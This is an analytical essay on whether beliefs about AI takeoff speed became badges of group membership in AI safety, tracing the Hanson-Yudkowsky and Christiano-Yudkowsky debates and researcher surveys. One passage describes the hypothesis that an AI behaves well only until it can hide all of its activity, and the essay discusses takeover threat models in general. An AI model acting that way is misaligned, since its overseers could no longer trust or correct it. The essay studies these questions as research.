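# Beliefs about AI takeoff as markers of group membership, and their effect on alignment research

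## What does "takeoff" mean, and when does a belief mark membership of a group?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People who work on AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophes, have disagreed about this period since 2008. Some expect a sudden takeoff, with a large jump in ability that the earlier trend did not predict. Others expect a gradual one, with no such jump, though it might still be very quick. The disagreement matters for alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, because methods that depend on practising with weaker systems would be of little use if the dangerous system arrived without similar, weaker ones before it.

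Much of the argument about takeoff took place within a small community. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, became known for expecting a sudden takeoff and for mathematical research on idealised reasoning. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. LessWrong is an online forum about reasoning and AI that Yudkowsky started in 2009. The Alignment Forum is a related, more technical site where only approved members can post. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many people are involved in several of these organisations and forums, and in a community this close, a forecast can become a sign of which group someone sides with. To judge whether that happened with takeoff, we need to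 know what people meant by the word and what evidence would show that a belief had become such a sign.

### Speed, continuity and the number of leaders

The phrase "takeoff speed" covers several questions. Calendar speed is how long the takeoff lasts. Continuity is whether ability follows a trend that forecasters could have predicted. Polarity is whether one project pulls far ahead or several advance together. *Takeoff*, a chapter of an online textbook from the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, treats these separately and describes continuity as a measure of surprise. A takeoff lasting a few months can be continuous if it follows a steep but foreseeable curve, and one lasting decades can contain jumps. The chapter notes that people often use "fast" and "discontinuous" as synonyms, and the LessWrong essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* tries to distinguish the two.

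Polarity and speed are only loosely related. A fast takeoff could let the first project pull ahead before its rivals can copy it, so people who expect a fast takeoff often expect a single winner too. But a company with a large enough lead in computing power could also pull away over several years.

Whether a takeoff looks continuous depends on what one measures. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* separates "capabilities takeoff", how quickly AI itself improves, from "impact takeoff", how quickly its effects on the world grow. Ajeya Cotra, in the newsletter *Planned Obsolescence*, sketches a fast takeoff in which AI fully automates AI research and becomes vastly superhuman within months. In her scenario, cognitive ability rises steeply but smoothly, while physical technology barely advances until the end, when centuries' worth of inventions arrive within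 months or less. Someone reading test scores inside an AI company would call that continuous, but most other people would call it a jump.

People also disagree about where takeoff starts and ends. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition, which Cotra calls the classic one, runs from human-level AI to superintelligence. Paul Christiano, the best-known advocate of gradual takeoff, defined it by the growth of world economic output. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) measures takeoff from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every domain, which takes 18 months at full speed in its model. Two forecasters who expect exactly the same events could therefore report different takeoff lengths.

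### The quarrel over "slow takeoff"

The word "slow" causes the most persistent confusion. In this debate it usually means gradual, and a gradual takeoff can bring powerful AI sooner. Suppose that human-level AI requires 100 units of research and that human researchers complete 10 units a year. If AI gives no useful help until it reaches human level, the work takes ten years. If AI tools double the pace after the fifth year, researchers finish the first 50 units in five years and the other 50 in two and a half. Human-level AI then arrives two and a half years earlier, and the world has already had useful AI for some time. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes the point with graphs in which the "slow" curve, when laid over the "fast" one, is higher at every point.

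Raemon (2024), in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, complained that the term "slow takeoff" had wasted a lot of time on LessWrong and would mislead policymakers, who would hear "slow" and assume they had years to spare. Raemon proposed "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard". One commenter was used to reading "fast" as the slope of the curve and found the old usage natural enough, but still wanted terms that state a prediction. The same commenter observed that people end up packing a whole worldview into such labels, and had taken "slow takeoff" as a reason for optimism, which goes well beyond a claim about the shape of a curve.

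The arithmetic above holds the difficulty of building human-level AI fixed, but people disagree about that difficulty. Cotra points out that someone who expects a slower takeoff probably also expects a longer wait before it begins. Davidson's model shows one reason. His median guess was that training human-level AI would take 10^36 arithmetic operations with 2020 algorithms. When he lowered that to about 10^31, takeoff became much faster, with a 40 percent chance of lasting less than a year and a 70 percent chance of lasting less than three. A lower requirement also means takeoff starts sooner. So a gradual takeoff means earlier AI if difficulty is fixed, but among people who disagree about difficulty, those who expect AI sooner may well also expect a faster takeoff.

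### Takeoff, timelines and risk

A person's timelines are their estimate of when human-level or transformative AI will arrive. Their risk estimate, often written p(doom), is the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Both are distinct from beliefs about takeoff. Two people can both expect human-level AI by 2030, while one expects a gradual takeoff with a small risk of catastrophe and the other expects a sudden takeoff and near-certain catastrophe.

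These beliefs influence one another. According to Cotra, arguments about AI risk a decade ago were often about timelines, but now even many sceptics expect what they call human-level AI within ten years or less. She suspects that they disagree with worried people about takeoff instead. Many sceptics think that automating scientific research would speed it up only modestly, which amounts to no takeoff. If a six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons, one country could impose its will on the rest, and a hostile AI would have the means to do without humans. Both fears are much weaker if the same lead yields only slightly better batteries. A view about takeoff can therefore be a good reason for a view about risk, so the fact that people hold the two together is poor evidence of tribalism.

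### Beliefs as badges

An identity marker is a belief that others use to tell which group a person belongs to, and that they reward or punish for that reason. A belief can be an identity marker whether or not it is true, and however people came to hold it. For example, belief in evolution is correct, and it marks social groups in parts of the United States.

The best-known account of how such beliefs affect reasoning is *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, by the legal scholar Dan Kahan (2016). Kahan starts by observing that Americans' views on whether humans are heating the planet tend to go with their views on whether concealed handguns raise the murder rate, even though the two questions depend on entirely separate evidence. He explains this by arguing that some factual positions have become a "badge of membership" in groups that people care about, and that people then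 credit information according to whether it suits their group's position.

He states the idea in terms of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how likely a claim seemed before the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A truth-seeker works out the ratio from the quality of the evidence, while someone engaged in politically motivated reasoning lets group loyalty determine it. Kahan describes an experiment in which participants judged whether a scientist was an expert on global warming. They all read that he was an MIT professor of meteorology and a member of the National Academy of Sciences, but some were told he thought the risk was high and others that he thought it was low. Participants gave the same credentials more weight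 when his conclusion suited their political side.

In *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition*, Kahan (2017) defines identity-protective cognition as the tendency to credit or dismiss evidence according to whether it fits the beliefs that prevail in one's group. On the issues that provoke it, the people best at avoiding scientific misconceptions are the most polarised, so intelligence and training would not protect AI researchers. Kahan argues that an ordinary citizen loses little by being wrong about the climate, because one person's opinion changes nothing except how friends regard it. A researcher who is wrong about takeoff may spend a career on the wrong problem, which is a strong reason to care about accuracy. But a researcher's colleagues, employers and funders often come from the same few circles, so disagreeing could also have worse consequences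 for a researcher than for an ordinary citizen.

Kahan's critics doubt that experiments like the one with the meteorologist show motivation. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that the usual study designs often undermine the conclusion that political motivation caused the result. Williams (2023) points out in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning* that the conclusion that suits a person's group is usually also the one the person already believes. Someone with good grounds for thinking global warming dangerous has some reason to doubt an expert who denies it, regardless of group loyalty. Williams still thinks that partisan motives bias people, and cites newer experiments that try to separate motives from prior beliefs. But he grants that much of the older evidence could also be explained by people having different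 information, trusting different sources or starting from different assumptions.

### Four tests

Four observable patterns would suggest that a belief about takeoff had become an identity marker. Each can also be explained without group identity, so useful evidence has to distinguish between the two explanations.

*Affiliation predicts the belief.* If takeoff views mark membership, knowing where someone works or posts should help an observer guess their views. Selection produces the same pattern, because people convinced by MIRI's arguments had a reason to apply there and people who found them weak had a reason to go elsewhere. Dated statements from before and after a person joined can distinguish selection from influence by showing whether the person already held the view or moved towards it after joining. Political scientists have records of this kind. Williams cites surveys that followed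 the same citizens over time and found them adjusting their beliefs to fit their party, and a study in which voters quickly revised their opinions when their party changed position.

A change of view after joining a group could still be deference, which means adopting a view because trusted people hold it, without judging the arguments oneself. It could also come from hearing better arguments. Anonymous surveys help a little. If people report more doubt in private than under their own names, social reward is probably affecting their public answers. If the answers match, the result is inconclusive, because identity-protective cognition is unconscious and the beliefs it produces are sincere. Disagreement inside an organisation counts against the marker hypothesis. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely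 by language models under human direction, says that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. The report covers timelines and risk, however, and takeoff views could be more uniform.

*The belief correlates with logically independent ones.* If people's views on takeoff reliably predicted their opinions on the interpretation of quantum mechanics, both would look like part of a set of beliefs shared by a group. But beliefs can also correlate because they are logically linked, as views on takeoff and risk plainly are. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract the chains of reasoning behind opinions about AI that guests gave on the Lex Fridman podcast. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and found that the conclusions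 contradicted each other in 82 percent. The differences came mainly from forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. For example, Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI capability will arrive and whether people could recover from failures.

People can have a motive for stating those reasons, so a change of mind is more revealing. Suppose someone stops believing in sudden takeoff. If the link to their risk estimate is logical, the estimate should shift by about as much as it had depended on that belief. If group membership explains why they hold these beliefs together, their other beliefs should mostly stay the same, and change when they move to a different group.

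*Dissenters are penalized socially.* People might lose friends, invitations or job prospects for holding the wrong view of takeoff. But a community that defers to competent people has to judge who is competent, partly by whether they give wrong answers. A doctor who denies that germs cause disease loses colleagues' respect for good reason. A team whose research assumes a sudden jump may also not want to hire someone who thinks the assumption is false. If two people argue equally badly, one for the popular conclusion and one for the unpopular one, and only the dissenter is penalized, competence does not explain the penalty. A penalty that spread to matters unrelated to AI, or lasted after events had proved the dissenter right, would also suggest that the belief marks membership.

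*The belief doesn't change in response to evidence that should change it.* It is hard to judge which evidence should change a belief. People who have read the same evidence and share a theory may all honestly agree that a new result is weak evidence. Someone who expects a jump only after AI crosses some threshold will learn little from smooth progress below it. Williams also cites formal work showing that two people who care only about accuracy can end up disagreeing more after seeing the same mixed evidence.

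Bayes' rule forbids counting every outcome as support. Suppose someone gives sudden takeoff a 60 percent probability and thinks the next generation of models has an even chance of showing a surprising jump. If a jump would raise their estimate to 70 percent, the absence of one must lower it to 50, because the two must average to the original 60. A forecaster who would raise their estimate after a jump but leave it unchanged without one is breaking the rule. To detect this, an observer needs to know what the forecaster said before the result came in, including what they would have concluded from the opposite result.

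Even a clear breach could result from either loyalty or confirmation bias, the habit of fitting new evidence to what one already thinks. Kahan separates the two by changing what a belief signals about group membership while keeping the evidence the same. If people react to that change, this would suggest loyalty, because confirmation bias gives them no reason to react. The closest equivalent outside a laboratory is a prominent member of a group changing sides without citing anything new, though followers who go along may again be deferring to someone whose judgement they trust.

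## How did views on takeoff come to divide AI safety researchers into camps?

The dispute began in November and December 2008, when Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued in dozens of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. MIRI later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was the debaters' word for an AI improving itself at explosive speed.

### Hanson's toolmakers and Yudkowsky's loop

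Hanson opened on 12 November with an imaginary company called UberTool. It owns a set of tools that help improve one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. He wrote that bursts of mutual improvement happen but usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the world's growth rate.

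Hanson's test case was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who saw by 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson doubted that a few more insights would have saved it, because most tools need thousands of small insights, built up across a large community of builders and users. Information also leaks between rivals, which lets them copy the leader. Since Engelbart's head start had not let his team pull far ahead of everyone else, Hanson saw little reason to expect that a small team of AIs would do so.

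Yudkowsky thought the comparison missed what was special about AI. Engelbart's tools helped his team, but they didn't improve the team's brains. In *Hard Takeoff* (2 December 2008), Yudkowsky argued that an AI that rewrites its own methods of thinking would also get better at rewriting them. He explained the difference with a bond. An investor who spends the interest earns the same amount every year, so total earnings follow a straight line, y = mt. An investor who reinvests it gets dy/dt = my, whose solution is the exponential y = e^(mt). He argued that a chain of such feedback loops should either peter out or "go FOOM". The AI would keep improving at a pace humans could follow only if the law of diminishing returns were exactly right, which he called a narrow keyhole.

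Readers immediately disputed Yudkowsky's keyhole argument. One asked how he could rule out a slow trajectory while admitting that nobody could calculate the trajectory. He replied that a person can estimate how small a target is without knowing where the projectile will land, and that human timescales are a small part of the possible range. The reader answered that humans would do all the early work on the AI, so it would start out at human speed. Another commenter pointed out that m, the growth rate, can take any value. The system doubles in about 23 years if m is 0.03 a year, and in about one year if m is 0.7. The equation is the same in both cases, so it doesn't determine how fast a real AI would improve.

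Yudkowsky had two further arguments. The first was that computers had advanced so much further than AI theory that getting the theory right might suddenly put a great deal of unused computing power to use. The second was that humans share about 95 percent of their DNA with chimpanzees yet achieve vastly more, which he took as a hint that there is a threshold where general intelligence suddenly becomes powerful. In 2008 he called this "only a light suggestion".

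Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on more than the later story of gradual versus sudden takeoff suggests. When Hanson listed factors that determine how far the best competitor pulls ahead, Yudkowsky accepted them all, added some of his own, and said that "Local vs. Global Takeoff" would have been a clearer title for the post. In the terms used earlier, they were arguing at least as much about polarity as about continuity.

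### The jump in *Superintelligence*

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) took these ideas to a much wider readership. Bostrom wrote the speed of takeoff as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Bostrom defined optimisation power as the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance as how hard the system is to improve. Past a point he called the crossover, the AI itself supplies most of the effort. If recalcitrance then stays constant while the effort grows in proportion to the AI's intelligence, intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom thought a takeoff, if one happened, would probably be explosive.

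The fraction describes what happens once AI is good at improving itself, but it doesn't show that earlier systems would be weak. For that, Bostrom needed a separate premise, which he offered as a possibility: a single missing insight might hold AI back for years, and its discovery might then take a system directly from below human level to far above it. In *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, Garfinkel (2020) called the jump up to human-level AI "sudden emergence" and what follows "explosive aftermath". People had often discussed the two together and assumed that each depended on the other. Tom Adamczewski has traced how writers on AI risk later came to rely less on sudden emergence. The dispute that split the field was mostly about sudden emergence, since Christiano and MIRI both expected very fast progress once AI reached human level.

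### February 2018

Three texts challenged the idea of a sudden jump in AI progress within two days. The first, on 23 February 2018, was AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do.) The page measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals. Chess programs, for example, made a jump of a bit over five years in 2007. Jumps of more than about ten years were rare on measures people cared about, and AI Impacts had verified only about five such jumps. It excluded cases where a quantity first rises from zero, since every new product does that.

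AI Impacts then examined the arguments that AI would be an exception. One was that intelligence might rest on a single simple algorithm, whose discovery would change everything at once. AI Impacts replied that people have invented many simple things, and few caused jumps. Another was that a finished AI could be copied onto millions of machines overnight. The same is true of a new audio player, which causes no jump because each machine already runs a slightly worse one. Self-improvement would create a feedback loop, but feedback loops are common and very rarely move fast enough to dominate the world. The researchers found none of the arguments convincing, said what evidence would change their minds on most of them, and called the question open.

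*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), published the next day, argued for gradual takeoff from two premises. The first is that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so somebody will make the worse version first. The second is that a slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would still transform the world almost as much. Powerful AI would therefore arrive in a world that weaker AI had already transformed. Christiano accepted that nuclear weapons were a major exception to the historical pattern but saw no comparable reason to expect one in AI.

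He also proposed a testable definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. Output now doubles roughly every 25 years, which is growth of about 2.8 percent a year. Doubling in four years takes about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one takes 100 percent. If output grew by 15, 18, 20 and 24 percent in successive years, it would slightly more than double, and if it then doubled again in the fifth year, the takeoff would be slow. If it grew by 3 percent a year right up to the year in which it doubled, the takeoff would be fast. The four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval starts, because any year in which output doubles lies inside a four-year interval in which it also doubles, so every takeoff would otherwise count as slow.

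Even the "slow" case therefore requires economic growth almost seven times faster than today's. The definition also depends on economic output, which regulation or slow adoption could hold down while AI advanced quickly. A reading group that discussed the essay complained that it conflated how fast takeoff would be in calendar time, how smooth it would be, and whether one project would lead.

Christiano thought a slow takeoff was more likely, but he gave a fast one about a one in three chance. In a later comment thread he put it at about 30 percent by his own definition, and at 10 to 20 percent for the stranger kind of world Yudkowsky had in mind. He had meant his threshold for a fast takeoff to be faster than any historical precedent. When another commenter pointed to a data series with two apparent precedents from around the agricultural revolution, he conceded that he had probably been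 wrong to think there were none, though he remained sceptical of the numbers.

### Three years without a full reply

The third text from that February, *Will AI see sudden progress?*, is a short post by Grace (2018), the leader of the AI Impacts project. Grace called the debate disappointing because it had changed so few minds, and remarked that much of the evidence seemed to be in personal conversations. A history based on forum posts may therefore date the split too late, since people may have taken sides in private years before anyone wrote about it.

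MIRI's first reactions were brief. Yudkowsky was grateful to Grace for raising the level of the debate but thought many steps needed spelling out. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, said that people had usually misread his position when they described it with the word "discontinuity". He expected teams to build AI in different ways, and some designs to improve much faster than others. A new system could then overtake all of human knowledge in an afternoon without any break in its own learning curve. Grace answered that by "discontinuity" she usually meant one system doing much better than the previous one.

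In 2019, when a LessWrong user asked for rebuttals to the 2018 essays, Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that his colleagues were the most prominent proponents of fast takeoff and hadn't had time to write a thorough response. He warned readers not to conclude from the silence that Yudkowsky, Soares and others now agreed with Christiano or thought the disagreement was unimportant. He also didn't want other researchers to pause their work while they waited for a response.

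Bensinger's plausible explanation was that the researchers had other priorities and their views had many parts to set out. Still, for more than three years readers knew which side MIRI was on without having its full answer to the best-known case against it. Some readers deferred to people who held the opposing view. One participant in the 2019 thread basically believed the arguments for gradual takeoff but had not fully accepted the conclusion, because many people still believed the opposite. Deferring can be sensible when informed people disagree, but it also lets a view persist because of who holds it.

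Others did respond to the arguments. Under the LessWrong copy of Grace's post, *Will AI See Sudden Progress?*, one reader reported moving "quite strongly" towards continuous takeoff from a position of ignorance, and another agreed. A reader of Christiano's essay moved away from continuous takeoff. This reader already knew Christiano's view and had expected a careful defence of it to be more persuasive, so they counted the essay falling short as evidence against the view. That inference is legitimate under the rule about conserving evidence explained earlier.

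### The dialogues of 2021

On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky went through "Takeoff speeds" passage by passage on a chat server, and then discussed it with Christiano, who wrote it. MIRI published the transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), that November. Yudkowsky began by rejecting the essay's description of his view, in which growth leaps from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent. His main forecast was that the economy would grow at about 5 percent a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds.

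He objected mainly to Christiano's second premise, arguing that a predecessor with 95 percent of the technology need not have even 10 percent of the effect. Nobody had built a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes did not fly 80 percent slower than the Flyer. A pile that could almost sustain a nuclear chain reaction did precede the first reactor that could, but only by an hour.

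In a nuclear reactor, a smooth change in design can produce an abrupt change in output. Yudkowsky compared a reactor in which each neutron leads to an average of 0.999 new ones with a reactor in which the average is 1.001. After 10,000 rounds, the number of neutrons has fallen by a factor of about 22,000 in the first and grown by about the same factor in the second. He thought self-improving AI might cross a similar threshold, with systems that are mediocre at improving themselves appearing days or even hours before systems that are great at it.

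Other thresholds were external to the AI. An AI that can hide 95 percent of what it is doing has good reason to behave well, but loses that reason once it can hide everything, so a small gain in ability could bring a sudden change in behaviour. Regulation would also make the warning signs harder to notice. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if approval takes up most of the time.

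He also relied on the comparison with chimpanzees far more than in 2008. Evolution adds a modest number of genes at a time, he argued, and a few changes to something like a chimpanzee brain produced minds able to master mathematics, nuclear physics and space flight. He concluded that there must be some way to gain a great many abilities at once, and that AI developers might stumble on it too. He had once called this evidence a light suggestion, but now he said it showed that such a way exists, or "very strongly hints it".

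Christiano had answered the chimpanzee argument in 2018 by arguing that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so simple changes that would have made them much better at both could go unused for a long time. He expected AI companies to look for useful abilities and take an easy improvement as soon as they found it. Yudkowsky replied that evolution had not selected humans for building nuclear plants either. Humans became general enough to build them by making hand axes and outwitting each other, and he saw no reason why optimising for usefulness must produce the particular smooth curve that Christiano assumed.

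Christiano argued more broadly that competition makes progress mostly gradual in fields with a lot of money and effort. Many groups in these fields work on every approach that looks promising, so crude versions appear early. A new technology usually starts out worse than the one it will replace, and in a big field investors notice it well before it takes the lead. Small teams can still surprise people in neglected areas, but AI was ceasing to be neglected. In response to arguments about self-improvement, he said that a mediocre self-improver would come before a great one and would already have sped up research.

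Richard Ngo had already criticised Christiano's reply about chimpanzees in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), but moved only slightly towards expecting very fast takeoff, because the argument covers a small part of what matters. That small shift seems about right. The chimpanzee case shows that a jump is possible, but not that heavily funded companies would fail to find the intermediate steps. Competition makes a jump less likely, as Christiano argues, but it matters little if the threshold lies in the technology itself, as it did with the bomb.

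### How the sides got their names

In 2008 the disagreement was between two people, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, rather than between organisations. Hanson's replies had titles such as "Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism". He was a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, so affiliation was a poor guide to who believed what. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in person in June 2011, according to Dai and Crowley's Alignment Forum entry, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Outsiders could take a side without joining a group. When MIRI's book of the debate came out, a blogger at Econlib (2013) agreed "conditionally" with "Robin" that superintelligence would arrive gradually, but doubted that it would arrive at all.

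Writers were using organisational labels soon after the 2018 essays. In the comments under "Takeoff speeds", one writer summarised "the MIRI position" and compared "MIRI/Christiano disagreements" with "MIRI/Hanson disagreements". Christiano wrote of "fast takeoff proponents", and also of "our crowd", which included both sides. By 2020 forum writers were referring to "the MIRI people", but the label for the opposing side was still usually one man's name. After the 2021 dialogues, a commenter used "Paulian" and "Yudkowskian" as adjectives, and *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a retrospective, presented the dialogues as Christiano's "soft takeoff" against Yudkowsky's "hard takeoff".

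The blogger Scott Alexander spread this version most widely. His *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) describes one contest running from 2008, with the "gradualist torch" passing from Hanson to Christiano. It is a good guide to the arguments. For example, Alexander tests the chimpanzee analogy by scaling it to the history of AI research. Humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor seven million years ago, which is 1.4 percent of the 500 million years since complex animals appeared. The same share of the history of AI research is about a year, and an AI that went from chimpanzee level to human level in a year would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition. Alexander calls this comparison very unlikely and forced, and ends up closer to Christiano. He argues that after a long period of gradual progress, expecting a huge jump soon requires positive evidence.

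He reports two measures of how readers reacted. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the probability of a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition fell by about 4 points, to 69 percent. An informal survey asked people to place themselves on a scale from 1, "strongly Paul", to 9, "strongly Eliezer", and the median moved from 5 to 7. Unlike the forecast, the survey measures agreement with a person rather than a belief about takeoff, so someone could move toward Yudkowsky because of his views on regulation, deception or the general hopelessness of the situation. The survey is early evidence that people had come to treat the two names as positions. But the two-point shift after the debate suggests that group membership did not fix readers' answers.

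Part of Alexander's account is from memory, since he was among the readers in 2008. Writing fourteen years later, he describes an audience of thousands and a debate with iconic status among transhumanists. He also says he is presenting scattered posts and chat logs as if everything had happened at once. The posts confirm who argued what and when, but they fit less neatly into a single line of argument from Hanson to Christiano. Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of human brains running on computers, and Christiano thought many of Hanson's more detailed claims were irrelevant to the case for slow takeoff and distracted from its strongest part.

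Framing the debate as one between two people also leaves others out. Soares was at MIRI and rejected the word "discontinuity". MIRI housed AI Impacts when the project published its case against expecting a jump. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo did not work at MIRI but put the probability of hard takeoff at 70 percent, or about 85 percent under Christiano's definition. Raemon thought some people went along with Christiano because his world sounded rosier, but argued that it might be the more frightening of the two because the situation could change too fast for anyone's plans to survive.

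Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a prediction they disagreed on. Christiano expected steady growth, and Yudkowsky expected steady growth followed by sudden death, so their forecasts for the next few years looked much the same. Three months later they found one bet, on when an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, but Alexander was unsure how it connected to the rest of their argument. When he returned to the subject in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the question had become how many years would pass between AI that could do 20 percent of jobs and AI that could do all of them.

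## Do surveys show that beliefs follow affiliation?

The first two tests for an identity marker are whether affiliation predicts a belief, and whether people hold that belief together with others that are logically unrelated to it. A good survey could apply both tests by asking a large sample of alignment researchers where they work, whether they expect a sudden or a gradual takeoff, and what they think about some unrelated subjects. Nobody seems to have published such a survey. The existing ones measured risk estimates, timelines or general attitudes to AI, and only a few asked about anything close to takeoff.

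### Risk estimates at MIRI and elsewhere

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions about existential risk to about 117 people who worked at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute or the Center for Human-Compatible AI, or had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four replied, or about 38 percent. One question was how likely it is that the future will be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended. This question measures estimates of risk, not beliefs about takeoff.

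The five respondents who named MIRI as their employer gave a mean of 0.8 and a median of 0.7. The 22 who named another organisation gave a mean of 0.28 and a median of 0.26. Five people is a very small sample, but since no answer could exceed 1, that mean and median imply that none of the five answered below 0.6. Someone who knew that a respondent worked at MIRI could have guessed their answer fairly well, and one EA Forum user predicted before seeing the results that MIRI's estimates would be much higher than other people's.

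The true gap could be larger or smaller. Seventeen respondents didn't name an employer, and their mean was 0.45. Bensinger had sent the survey to 17 people at MIRI, and as many as 12 of those people could be in that group. He also warned that respondents knew he gave AI risk a high probability and that some had followed the forum argument that led him to run the survey, either of which could have influenced their answers.

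Forum users also compared the anonymous answers with about 15 earlier estimates, most of them made publicly by researchers. The survey's figures were higher than most of these, as we would expect if people were afraid of sounding alarmist under their own names. But three earlier anonymous surveys gave lower figures than Bensinger's, so anonymity alone doesn't explain the difference.

One of those three was Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's August 2020 survey, which covered several of the same organisations. Their respondents gave a median of 10 percent for an existential catastrophe due to AI, compared with 30 percent in Bensinger's survey, even though their question was broader and included deliberate misuse. Only one of the 43 respondents who gave an affiliation was from MIRI, but that accounts for little of the difference, because removing the five known MIRI answers from Bensinger's data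 lowers his mean only from 0.40 to about 0.35. Bensinger suggested that the answer format mattered. The 2020 survey listed fourteen options below 10 percent and only two above 90, which may have made low answers look normal. Small differences between employers mean little if two surveys of overlapping groups can differ this much. The MIRI gap is much bigger than that, but Bensinger's data can't show whether people became more worried after joining MIRI or joined because they were already worried.

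### The "Superintelligence" scenario

The 2020 survey also included the closest question to sudden takeoff that anyone has asked a broad group of AI safety researchers. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent the survey to 135 researchers, and 75 (56 percent) responded. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" option. In the scenario called "Superintelligence", after Bostrom's book, a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.

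This is a rough proxy for beliefs about takeoff. It combines speed with polarity, so someone who expects several AIs to make a sudden jump together might give the scenario a low probability. The question is also conditional on a catastrophe, so a researcher who gives sudden takeoff only a 5 percent chance, but sees no other way for AI to destroy civilisation, should give the scenario close to 100 percent.

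The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10 and 12.5 percent, but individuals disagreed widely. At least one respondent gave each scenario 70 percent or more. To judge how divided the group was, the organisers compared the answers with a case of complete polarisation, in which respondents form six equal camps and each camp is certain of a different option. For any one scenario, a sixth of the respondents would then answer 100 percent and the rest 0, so the mean would be about 17 percent. The first group would be five sixths away from the mean and the others one sixth away, which makes the average distance:

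(1/6 × 5/6) + (5/6 × 1/6) = 2 × 1/6 × 5/6 ≈ 0.28, or 28 percentage points

The observed averages ranged from 9 to 18 points, and the figure for "Superintelligence" was 13, so researchers were far from being split into six pure camps.

A smaller camp could still exist. Suppose one researcher in ten gave "Superintelligence" 80 percent and everyone else gave it 10. The mean would be 17 percent and the average distance from it about 13 points, the same as in the survey. The middle half of the real answers ran from 5 to 20 percent, which rules out an even split between firm believers and firm sceptics but is compatible with a small group of believers. We would need the answers broken down by organisation to know whether such a group worked in the same place. The published results don't include that breakdown, and it could hardly have settled the question, since only one respondent is known to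 be from MIRI.

Respondents' median confidence in their answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, where 0 meant choosing at random. This low confidence makes it less likely that most of them were defending a settled group position, although a person can be loyal to a general view and still regard any exact number as a guess.

The survey also offers some evidence that respondents' views had shifted. Sixty-nine percent said they had lowered their probability for "Superintelligence" since their first year in the field. The organisers cautioned that this may not mean they found a fast takeoff less plausible. The probabilities have to add up to 100 percent, and most of the rival scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. Someone who once gave "Superintelligence" 60 percent could move 20 points to a newly described danger that might come first, without changing their mind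 about takeoff. The figure also relies on respondents' memories of their earlier views.

### Company researchers and academics

A more recent study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), deals more directly with takeoff. It is based on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 of the 182 researchers invited, about 14 percent. It defines an intelligence explosion as AI developing better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people. This corresponds to the "explosive aftermath" that Garfinkel distinguished from the jump up to human level. Seven of the participants worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five worked at smaller or less specialised firms and at nonprofits.

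Participants' beliefs differed by affiliation. Most of the company researchers saw a clear path from incremental improvements to AI that automates AI research. The academics were more divided, more often expected obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs, and were more sceptical of explosive growth. Participants also reported that colleagues at similar institutions tended to share their views.

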